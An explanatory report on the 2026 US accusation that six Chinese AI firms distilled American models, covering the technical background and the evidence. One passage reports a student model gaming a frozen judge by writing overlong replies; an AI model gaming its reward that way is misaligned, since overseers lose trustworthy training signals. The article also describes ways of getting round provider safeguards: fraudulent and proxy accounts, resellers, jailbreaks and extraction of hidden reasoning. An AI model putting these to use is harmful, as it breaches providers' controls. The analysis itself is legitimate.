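# The September 2026 US accusation that six Chinese AI companies copied American models

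## The accusation and the dispute in outline

On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their artificial intelligence (AI) models on answers they had collected in bulk and without permission from American models. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence from communications, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American networks, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). They made the accusation in Joint Cybersecurity Advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The American models belong to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok families. The agencies said the copying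 had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's government rejected the accusation the next day.

Distillation, the technique at the centre of the dispute, means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies called it legitimate and useful, but they object to unauthorised distillation, which uses the outputs of a model whose provider forbids the practice.

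Similar charges had been building for months. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, warned federal agencies of "industrial-scale" campaigns run mostly from China (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on many tests. Within about a week Kratsios accused the company of "stealing proprietary US technology" (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Three security agencies backed the September advisory, which extended the charge to six companies shortly before an expected meeting between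 Presidents Trump and Xi.

DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025 with its R1 model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes Qwen. In Shanghai, MiniMax makes the M series and StepFun makes Step. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, makes GLM. Chinese models compete largely on price, and many businesses prefer them to more powerful but more expensive American ones, as The New Indian Express noted in *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026).

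### What a language model is and how it learns

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The result of each calculation depends on the model's parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

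Most people use language models through a chat page, where they type a prompt and read a reply. Businesses more often use an API, which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers, and they pay for the answers by the token. A program can send a million prompts through an API without anyone typing them, which makes copying at scale practical.

Anthropic counted its alleged losses in exchanges, each made up of one prompt and its reply. The agencies gave their total in tokens as well, and the two measures can differ widely because an exchange may be a sentence or many pages long. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build the open Olmo models, worked out a rough conversion in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the traffic that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would total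 about 150 to 400 billion tokens.

Developers train a model in stages. The longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text and so picks up grammar, facts and much general competence. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example prompts paired with the desired answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers and the developer's software adjusts it towards those that score well. The score may come from a simple check, such as whether a sum is correct or a piece of code works.

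Much of the argument over the Chinese companies depends on the difference between these two training stages. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good replies, so a company can train directly on another model's answers. Those answers are much less useful in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. How much a company gains from distillation therefore depends partly on how much of its model's final ability comes from each stage.

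Many recent models also write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace is usually more useful for training another model than the answer alone, because it contains the method. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert said that data for supervised fine-tuning would be very hard to train on without it. Many providers now hide the trace or show only a summary, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped displaying Gemini's because it feared distillation. The agencies list the extraction of hidden reasoning among the companies' more advanced tactics.

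Models also differ in who holds their weights. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means that its developer publishes the weights and anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic keeps the weights and customers can only send it prompts on Anthropic's terms. Publishing the weights is hard to undo. The developer can no longer switch the model off or see what people do with it, and if the model was trained partly by distillation, whatever it gained that way spreads with the weights.

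### Teacher and student

Suppose a company wants to offer banks an assistant that answers customers' questions about lost cards and late payments. Its largest model does this well, but its replies are slow and too expensive. The company has the large model answer several hundred thousand such questions, discards the poor replies, and trains a much smaller model on the rest. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The student may end up almost as good as the teacher on questions about lost cards and cost much less to run, though it would do far worse on a physics problem.

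AI companies routinely distill their own models, as Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that accused the three Chinese labs. The student model doesn't always stay behind its teacher. For a while, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that lead to good internal distillation from versions of Opus.

Distillation is a routine production step when a company owns both models, but using a competitor's model as the teacher can breach a contract. The leading American providers' terms of use have long barred customers from using outputs to build competing models. It is also technically harder. A company that owns both models can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which is far more informative than the chosen token alone. An outsider sees only the replies, often without the reasoning trace. This narrower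 form is called query-based distillation, and it is the only kind available to a company copying Claude or a closed GPT model.

Anthropic and others also restrict access by region, which hinders Chinese companies. The agencies allege that the six got around such limits through cloud providers, third-party services that offer many models in one place, and "transfer stations". Transfer stations are grey-market resellers that use their own accounts to pass customers' requests to American models.

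Anthropic says that copying a model lets a rival acquire its abilities much faster and at far lower cost than the original developer could. Lambert adds a reason particular to China, where companies have limited access to the advanced chips that models train and run on. A Chinese company does not need its own chips to produce the answers it gets from an American model, and an API account is much easier to get than smuggled chips.

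American labs can lawfully train on the output of Chinese models, at least when those models are open-weight. Thinking Machines, an American lab, pretrained its Inkling model independently but used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its supervised fine-tuning. The investment firm Sequoia Capital pointed out that the equivalent use of GPT or Claude is not allowed. Chinese officials call this difference a double standard. An American provider could reply that Moonshot, unlike Anthropic, chose to publish its weights.

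### Four views

The agencies say the six companies evaded American safeguards to extract proprietary abilities. They say the scale of this extraction makes distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy and threatens US technological leadership.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying it has no basis in fact or law. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models, and that Washington is invoking national security to protect a monopoly.

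Others credit the Chinese companies' own engineering. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that Chinese labs distil American models and that this is useful, but argues that the large gains come from reinforcement learning, which the labs have to build for themselves.

American critics of restriction, including Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, set out their position in a joint letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that the government should use targeted legal and commercial remedies against unlawful extraction, and should not restrict distillation itself or open-weight models.

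These positions overlap more than the language of the dispute suggests. Lambert, whose view is close to Beren's, still thinks Anthropic's concern is fair. Google and OpenAI signed the July letter within days, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both sell mostly closed models and the agencies list Gemini and GPT among the models they say were copied. Anthropic had not signed it.

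In July, when the accusation concerned Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attached to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Both claims could be true, but the second is mainly useful as a defence if the first turns out to be false.

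### The questions that divide them

The agencies' account of what each company did is detailed in places, down to the versions of the American models, but it is disputed. They allege, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced public model. When Kratsios made the same claim in July, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had been public for only about two weeks before K3 appeared. Lambert also thinks the dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 mattered, but they don't settle whether Moonshot learned from earlier versions of Claude. The agencies are vaguer about the Chinese state's role. They say it was "likely" aware, which falls well short of saying it directed the companies, as The Next Web pointed out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

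The number of answers a student model is trained on is a poor guide to how much ability it gains from the teacher model. Lambert reports many cases in which adding a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse, and says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Cutting off the Chinese companies' access to American models would hurt them badly if the agencies are right that distillation is the core of what they do, but would barely slow them down if Beren is right.

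The rise of the Chinese models could have explanations other than copying, and the same evidence often fits more than one. Moonshot claims that a new architecture gives K3 two and a half times as much intelligence per unit of computing. But K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks while lagging well behind them in mathematics and in an independent British test of cyber capabilities. The Decoder observed in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* that gaps like these could point to distillation. They could also appear if a company with limited computing power concentrated on the skills its customers pay for.

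The dispute is partly about whether anyone broke the law, and if so which law. Breaching a provider's terms of use is a contract matter, regardless of how much the student model learned. "Theft" is a larger claim, and several of the experts whom Shen quoted in July rejected it, arguing that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The Commerce Ministry goes further and attacks the contracts, calling broad geographic restrictions an abuse of market power. CyberScoop noted in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* that authors, artists and media organisations are also suing American developers over the material used to train their models.

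The final question is whether providers can stop the copying, and how much their efforts would harm everyone else. The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected to altering replies because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Lambert doubts that any such programme can fully succeed while the best models remain on sale through an API. He expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect.

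## How one model is trained on another's answers

A company that distils Claude or GPT from outside has only text to work with. Buying that text is fairly cheap by the standards of AI development. The company needs more skill to choose what to ask, throw out bad answers and train its own model on the rest.

### From a list of skills to a training set

The company first decides which skills it wants its student model to learn, because the model can already do many things well and replies about those would be wasted. The agencies say the Chinese companies targeted particular skills, including software engineering, legal work and customer service dialogue.

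Next it needs prompts that exercise those skills, which it can take from real users or have the teacher write. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-5 answer them. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had the teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, write tasks for web agents, which are models that operate a browser to carry out a task. They generated 250 imaginary users with different backgrounds and goals. For each user, Gemini explored six test websites and wrote two tasks per site, for a total of 3,000 tasks. It also wrote a hint for each task describing what success would look like, such as a confirmation message on a settings page.

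Prompts produced in bulk tend to resemble one another. Anthropic published an approximation of one it had received, a request to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. A single prompt like that is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

In Lù and Reddy's experiment, the teacher, Gemini, then attempted each task on a freshly reset website without the hints. The researchers recorded every page it received, its reasoning and each action it chose.

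Some replies will be wrong, and a student model trained on them learns the mistakes too. The company can test code by running it and compare other replies with known answers where these exist. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had a large Qwen model answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, had it retry those it got wrong, and kept about 283,000 correct replies. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the replies they kept probably include some with bad reasoning that reached the right option by chance.

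When a task has no answer key, a model can grade the attempts. Lù and Reddy gave Gemini the record of each attempt, along with the hint, and asked whether the attempt had succeeded. They kept 2,322 of the 3,000. Without this filter, the student had more data to learn from, but its success rate on a standard test of web tasks fell from 41.5% to 37.0%. They had not checked Gemini's judgments against human ones, so nobody knows how many failed attempts it marked as successful.

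The last step is supervised fine-tuning on the remaining replies. According to *SODA* (2026), training adjusts the student to predict only the reply's tokens, with the prompt as context. Lù and Reddy's records contained 16,353 individual steps. They trained their student, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, on these for two passes, using four to eight graphics processors. DeepSeek openly used the same method with its own R1 data. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples for two or three passes.

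### What a reply leaves out

Suppose the bank's assistant from the earlier example has written "Your card has been", and the next token can only be "blocked", "replaced" or "lost". The teacher gives these tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Early in training, the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Someone who owns both models can train the student to reproduce all three numbers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave this method the name "distillation", building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. Training reduces the divergence between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q:

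D(p‖q) = Σ p(k) × ln[p(k) / q(k)], summed over every possible token k

For the three tokens this gives

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues used the cross-entropy, −Σ p(k) × ln q(k), but while the teacher stays fixed the two differ only by a constant, so training changes the student in the same way.

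They also made the probabilities more even before training by dividing each model's raw scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the unlikely tokens count for more.

The small probabilities a teacher gives to unlikely options contain information about how it generalises. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still a many times larger chance than of being a carrot. They tested the idea with handwritten digits by removing every 3 from the student's training images. The student could still learn from the teacher's probabilities which 2s or 8s looked a little like a 3. After the researchers corrected the student's bias against a digit it had never seen, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in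 the test.

A customer who buys replies gets none of this. The reply says "blocked", and nothing in it shows whether the teacher gave that token 0.7 or 0.99. The student can only learn to make the replies it has received more likely. For prompts x and replies y, training minimises

L = −Σ ln q(y | x), summed over all the pairs in the dataset

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that product, is a sum over tokens. "Blocked" has a probability of 0.5, so it adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

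Kim and Rush (2016) developed this approach for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences would have meant summing over every possible translation, which is impossible in practice. They instead trained it on one translation per sentence, the most probable that a search could find. For German–English, the top translation from a simple search accounted for only about 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Their best student still ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

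In principle, text alone could be enough. If the dataset contained many samples of the teacher's choice at this exact point, "blocked" would appear in about seven replies out of ten, and the student's average loss would be 0.887 nats. Of this, 0.802 comes from the teacher's randomness, which no training can remove. The remaining 0.085 is the divergence from before, so minimising the loss also minimises the divergence.

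Estimating the probability of "lost" to within about one percentage point would take roughly 900 replies that all reached "Your card has been". Long replies soon diverge, so most points in them occur only once in the dataset. One time in ten, the only example will continue with "lost", and training will push the student towards the teacher's least likely choice. These errors tend to cancel out over a large and varied dataset, which is one reason an outsider needs so much text.

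Even if a provider published its probabilities, they might not help a rival much. Chi and colleagues point out that two companies' models may divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be matched token by token. They also found that plain imitation copies phrasing. A student fine-tuned on GPT-5's replies shared more short word sequences with GPT-5 than one they trained partly by reinforcement learning, but its answers scored lower for quality.

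### The working and the answer

If a customer asks how much interest they owe and the teacher replies with only the amount, the student has just a few tokens to learn from, and they don't show how to calculate the next customer's interest. If the reply includes the working, the student can learn from every line, each of which follows from the ones before. The student also learns to write out such lines itself, which gives it intermediate results to build on when solving a new problem.

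Griot and colleagues measured how much reasoning traces help by training the same student models on different versions of the same kind of data. A student with 9 billion parameters reached 86.2% accuracy when trained on full reasoning traces and 78.1% when trained on answers alone. A student with 0.8 billion parameters reached 52.8% and 39.0%. These runs adjusted only a small added set of weights. When the researchers adjusted all the weights, the larger student trained on answers alone dropped to 55.0% and nearly always kept writing until it hit the length limit. This suggests that training had broken down and that the missing reasoning was not the only problem. All the students were far smaller than Kimi K3, and the gap may be different for a model of its size.

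In Lù and Reddy's experiment, the student succeeded on 31.0% of web tasks before training and 41.5% after. When trained without the teacher's reasoning traces, it reached only 33.6%, so about three quarters of the gain depended on them. But the teacher, Gemini, completed more of the training tasks when the researchers limited how long it could think.

Providers that hide the trace often show a summary, which is still useful for training, though less so than the full trace. Griot and colleagues had other models shorten the Qwen teacher's traces to about 14% or 9% of their original length. The 9-billion-parameter student reached 83.0% and 81.5% respectively, well above the answers-only result. However, those models were given the full trace and told to keep the essential steps. A provider writes its summaries for customers and can leave out whatever would help a competitor, so real summaries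 are probably less useful. A company can also use the answers and summaries to reconstruct the reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that students learned more from reasoning reconstructed this way than from another model's answers and summaries themselves.

For agents, the equivalent of the working is a record of tool use, which gives the model's input, reasoning and action at each step. A final answer such as "the order has been cancelled" shows almost nothing about how to find the right menu. A record of seven steps (the average in Lù and Reddy's data) shows which page to open, what to look for and when to stop.

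Such records cover only the situations that the teacher got into, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) points out. A student that clicks the wrong link lands on a page for which it has no example, is then more likely to make another mistake, and moves further from the situations in its training data. Much of its training also goes into copying the teacher's style of reasoning instead of its choice of actions. The student assigns much lower probabilities to the tokens in the teacher's reasoning than to those in its actions. The action that fixes a mistake accounted for only a few per cent of the training loss, and most of the rest came from the reasoning around it.

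Their remedy was to let the student try first. The teacher reads a failed attempt, finds the earliest mistake and rewrites the steps from there on in the student's style. Students trained this way did roughly 5 to 11 percentage points better than those trained by the alternatives, including plain imitation. The method still needs only text from the teacher, but that text must address each student's failures, so replies collected earlier aren't enough.

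### The teacher as judge

In reinforcement learning, a simple check can score the student model's attempts at arithmetic and at much code. A strong model can also score work that a simple check can't easily judge, such as a legal memo or a proof whose last line may be a lucky guess.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show how this works with text alone, using GPT-5.2 as one of their teachers. For each problem, the teacher compared four of its own answers with eight attempts by a small student. From the differences it wrote a list of criteria and gave each a weight w. It then checked every attempt against every criterion, without information about who had written it, and recorded v = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The student's reward was the weighted share of criteria it passed:

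r = Σ wv / Σ w

One of their problems was whether n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 can ever be a multiple of 2024. It can't, because the first three terms equal n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even, so the whole expression is odd, while every multiple of 2024 is even. The criteria had weights of 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3, for a total of 22. One attempt had a correct factorisation and coherent reasoning but lacked the general argument about odd and even numbers, so it lost 5 points and scored 17/22, or 0.77. Another had a made-up derivation and a guess of 337. It got credit only for stating an answer, and scored 5/22, or 0.23.

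A judge giving a single overall mark rated the same two attempts at 0.70 and 0.55. The wider gap is useful because this form of reinforcement learning depends on differences in score between attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts score alike, the student learns nothing. On a set of competition problems, Hong and colleagues also found that these scores separated right from wrong answers much better than the teacher's token probabilities, which an outsider can't get.

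Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude in this way, by having it grade answers against rubrics. It also says that distillers have used Claude to generate the large numbers of tasks that reinforcement learning requires. If so, Beren's distinction between distillation and reinforcement learning is less clear-cut than it appears, because a company can get part of what it needs for reinforcement learning from a competitor's model. The company still has to build the training software and find the computing power to generate attempts at the tasks and train on them.

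Using the teacher as a judge also requires access to it throughout training. At one request per attempt, grading eight attempts at each of the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems that Hong and colleagues used would take about 136,000 requests for a single pass. Anthropic attributed a little over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, enough for about one such pass if DeepSeek had used them for nothing else.

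Chi and colleagues avoided the need for continuing access by training a judge of their own. They had already collected GPT-5's replies, and they trained a second model, D, to give those replies higher scores than the student's. Its training minimises

−ln σ(D(teacher's reply) − D(student's reply))

where σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The student then learns by reinforcement to raise its own score. The judge has to keep learning alongside it. When the researchers froze the judge, the student found a flaw after about 300 training steps and began writing extremely long replies. With this method a company needs the teacher only while it collects the replies, so closing its accounts afterwards would not stop the training.

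### What the data costs and how companies get it

A dataset of one million replies averaging 4,000 tokens each would contain 4 billion tokens. That is somewhat more replies than DeepSeek had samples for its own student models. At an assumed price of $15 per million output tokens, the replies would cost $60,000. A company that discarded as large a share of them as Lù and Reddy did would pay nearly 30% more for each reply it kept.

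Prompts add to this cost, and for agents they can make up most of it. Ishmam and Marino note that a text version of one web page can run to thousands of tokens. The agent needs a new version at each step.

The alleged campaigns were much larger than this example. Lambert estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, which would cost between $2.25 million and $6 million at the same assumed price. That is probably too high even if the assumed price is right, because part of the traffic was prompts, which providers usually charge less for.

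The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that the company allegedly acquired by distillation. If they mean the price of the teacher model's replies, the omission may be small, since even 10 billion tokens would cost only $150,000 at the assumed rate of $15 per million. The objection is stronger if they mean the cost of developing the teacher model, which a buyer of its replies does not have to pay. The agencies did no independent accounting, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

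Getting access is harder for a Chinese company than paying for it, because of the regional restrictions. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the agencies allege that some requests went to the American companies' own APIs, and others went through cloud providers, aggregators that offer many companies' models in one place, or networks of proxies, which include the transfer stations. SecureWorld reported that transfer stations charge a fraction of the official price and get round both Chinese and American access controls.

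The agencies allege that the companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The companies allegedly ran central routing systems too, which chose a model and route for each request, partly based on cost.

Ordinary businesses also buy AI in many of these ways. Cloud platforms and aggregators have customers around the world, and a company with no interest in distillation may route its requests centrally to save money. Transfer stations, by contrast, exist to get around restrictions, but they also serve people who only want to use the models. Anthropic reported that one reseller network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A provider that traces suspicious prompts to a transfer station therefore still has to find out who sent them and whether anyone trained a model on the replies.

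## The US agencies' case

The NSA, CISA and FBI claim to know who sent much of this traffic and how the replies were used. Their advisory names the American models that each of the six companies allegedly copied and, in several cases, the Chinese model they say benefited. SecureWorld called the advisory the US government's most detailed public account of the practice so far.

### What an advisory is

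The NSA is part of the Pentagon, CISA of the Department of Homeland Security, and the FBI of the Justice Department. They often issue joint cybersecurity advisories, usually to warn network operators about a group of hackers, describe its methods and suggest defences. In publishing this one, the agencies did not charge the six companies with a crime or impose sanctions on them, and no court has tested the claims. American AI companies do not have to follow the recommendations.

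The agencies marked the document for unrestricted sharing, so it can't include classified material. They may hold intercepted messages or account records that support their conclusions, but the public can't check any such evidence.

The agencies also sorted the alleged methods using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. SecureWorld took this as a sign that Washington wants the copying treated as hostile activity and not as a business dispute. The agencies mostly describe opening accounts under false pretences, sending prompts and collecting the replies. Some coverage has conflated such methods with breaking into a developer's network to copy a model's weights. In April, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities as cracking into American networks.

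### The accusations before September

OpenAI took its complaint to Congress on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House committee on competition with China. OpenAI said it had seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (the most capable models of their time), including by newly disguised methods (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

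Google published a threat report the same month describing a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The report attributed such extraction to companies and researchers around the world and did not single out China. In April, Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the House committee, nevertheless counted Google among the American companies that had accused Chinese ones. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February.

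The White House adopted the charge on 23 April, when Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) to the heads of federal agencies. He named no companies but wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. He added that there was "nothing innovative" about this.

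Kratsios also conceded that models built this way do not match the full performance of the originals, a point that later accusations tend to leave out. He wrote that they appear comparable on selected benchmarks and cost far less, as ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* recounted.

He promised that the government would help American companies detect the campaigns and defend themselves, and would look for ways to hold the culprits accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry the Chinese labs much.

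On 24 April the State Department sent its diplomats a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and told them to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The department wanted to warn other countries against using models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", as quoted in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. So by late April the US was also using the accusation to influence which country's models foreign customers chose.

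On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Its main purpose is to make the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. It also directs them to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Trump told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*. Those relationships could be one source of the detail in the September advisory, because the companies hold the account records.

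After Kimi K3 appeared in July, officials had to explain which kinds of distillation they objected to. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration treated small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development. It used the word "theft" only for industrial-scale copying through fraudulent accounts, evasion or breaches of an American company's terms. In the same week, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT. Less than seven weeks later, the agencies alleged that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and another model by the middle of the year.

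The companies complained first, and officials then repeated and expanded the charge, so the official accusations should not each be counted as an independent finding. In September the agencies still cited industry disclosures about networks that ran tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. But they also made claims that go well beyond what Anthropic and OpenAI had published in February, such as the list of GPT and Claude versions that StepFun allegedly used. That information must have come either from intelligence, which would independently corroborate the companies' claims, or from records that providers shared privately, which would only add detail to them.

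### From volume to "core"

The agencies' main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Since at least late 2024, the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests.
2. They concentrated on valuable skills such as reasoning, coding and work as agents, and sent anywhere from thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use".
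3. They built an organised system to keep the replies coming. It spreads requests over many accounts and providers, switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and checks whether the provider has started to degrade its answers.
4. Therefore distillation is "the core" of how these companies develop AI.

If the first three claims are true, they are good evidence that the copying was deliberate and sustained. An engineer who was only curious would not need automatic failover. A company that tests replies for tampering presumably expects the provider to object and needs unaltered replies for some purpose.

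The conclusion is harder to support, because "core" implies that the Chinese models depend on the American replies. The agencies would need to show how much worse the models would be without those replies. Instead, they cite the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate how much effort went into them.

The scale of the alleged copying is also ambiguous. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Even if it had received all 400 billion tokens in Lambert's highest estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax together, they would equal less than 3% of that. The copied data could still have mattered, because good fine-tuning data improves a model far more per token than ordinary web text. Lù and Reddy's student model improved by a third after training on only 2,322 recorded attempts.

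Some of the traffic may not have been used for training. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write and refine its own software. That may break Anthropic's rules, but it is ordinary use of a coding assistant.

The companies' willingness to pay is also weak evidence. At the price assumed earlier, the replies in Lambert's estimate would have cost at most $6 million. A large AI company might well spend that much, and build a routing system, to get data that was merely useful.

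Some details in the advisory are also reasons for caution. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though it is an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. These may be slips in an otherwise correct document, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully against release dates and licences.

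The published evidence supports a claim of large, organised copying much better than it supports the word "core". The agencies may have better classified evidence, such as a company's records of what went into a training run. The natural test for outsiders is what happens to the Chinese models if access to American ones ends.

### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies say that China's AI sector turned to a comprehensive distillation strategy "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government".

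SecureWorld noted that the agencies present no direct evidence that Beijing directed the practice, and that they infer it was aware of it. Awareness alone would not show that Beijing approved of the practice, helped with it or ordered it. CyberScoop described the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing but not directed, which goes further than the agencies' own wording.

The word "likely" weakens the claim further. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the writing standard for US intelligence analysts, defines it as a probability of 55% to 80%. The agencies do not say whether they followed that standard. If they did, they think there is at least a 20% chance that the Chinese government did not know.

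The claim's meaning also depends on the date. Anthropic's accusation was public after February 2026, so Chinese officials certainly knew of the charge by then, though not necessarily that it was true. If they already knew in late 2024, before any of this was public, that would be more significant, because it would suggest that they were following the companies' methods closely or that the companies had told them.

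If the companies acted for themselves, the obvious targets for US measures are the companies and the resellers who served them. Justifying measures against the Chinese state would require evidence that it did more than know about the copying.

### The claimed harms

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The NSA said in its announcement that distillation lets Chinese companies catch up without paying for the computing power, electricity and basic research that a frontier model requires, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

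Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a new model and expects to earn that back during the year before rivals match it. If copying shortens the lead to six months, the developer may recover only half of the money at the original price, and investors will be warier of funding the next model. The argument is familiar from drugs and films, and it is sound, but the size of the loss depends on how much sooner copying lets rivals catch up. That is uncertain because the question of how much the rivals' models depend on copying remains unanswered.

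A second harm is to US export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in order to slow the training of powerful models there. Anthropic argued in February that distillation undermines these controls because the provider's chips do part of the computation. The copying company still needs its own chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving customers, so distillation weakens the controls without making them pointless. Supporters of the controls conclude that Washington should tighten them. Advocacy groups have asked the White House to do more to keep Chinese companies from getting advanced chips, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

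The most serious claim, made by the NSA, is that advances in Chinese models enhance China's military and cyberattack capabilities, which it could use against the United States and its allies. The NSA adds that frontier models can pose significant risks to critical infrastructure, which includes power grids and water systems. The Chinese state could use Chinese models for attacks, and so could hackers anywhere, because many of the models are open-weight and can be downloaded.

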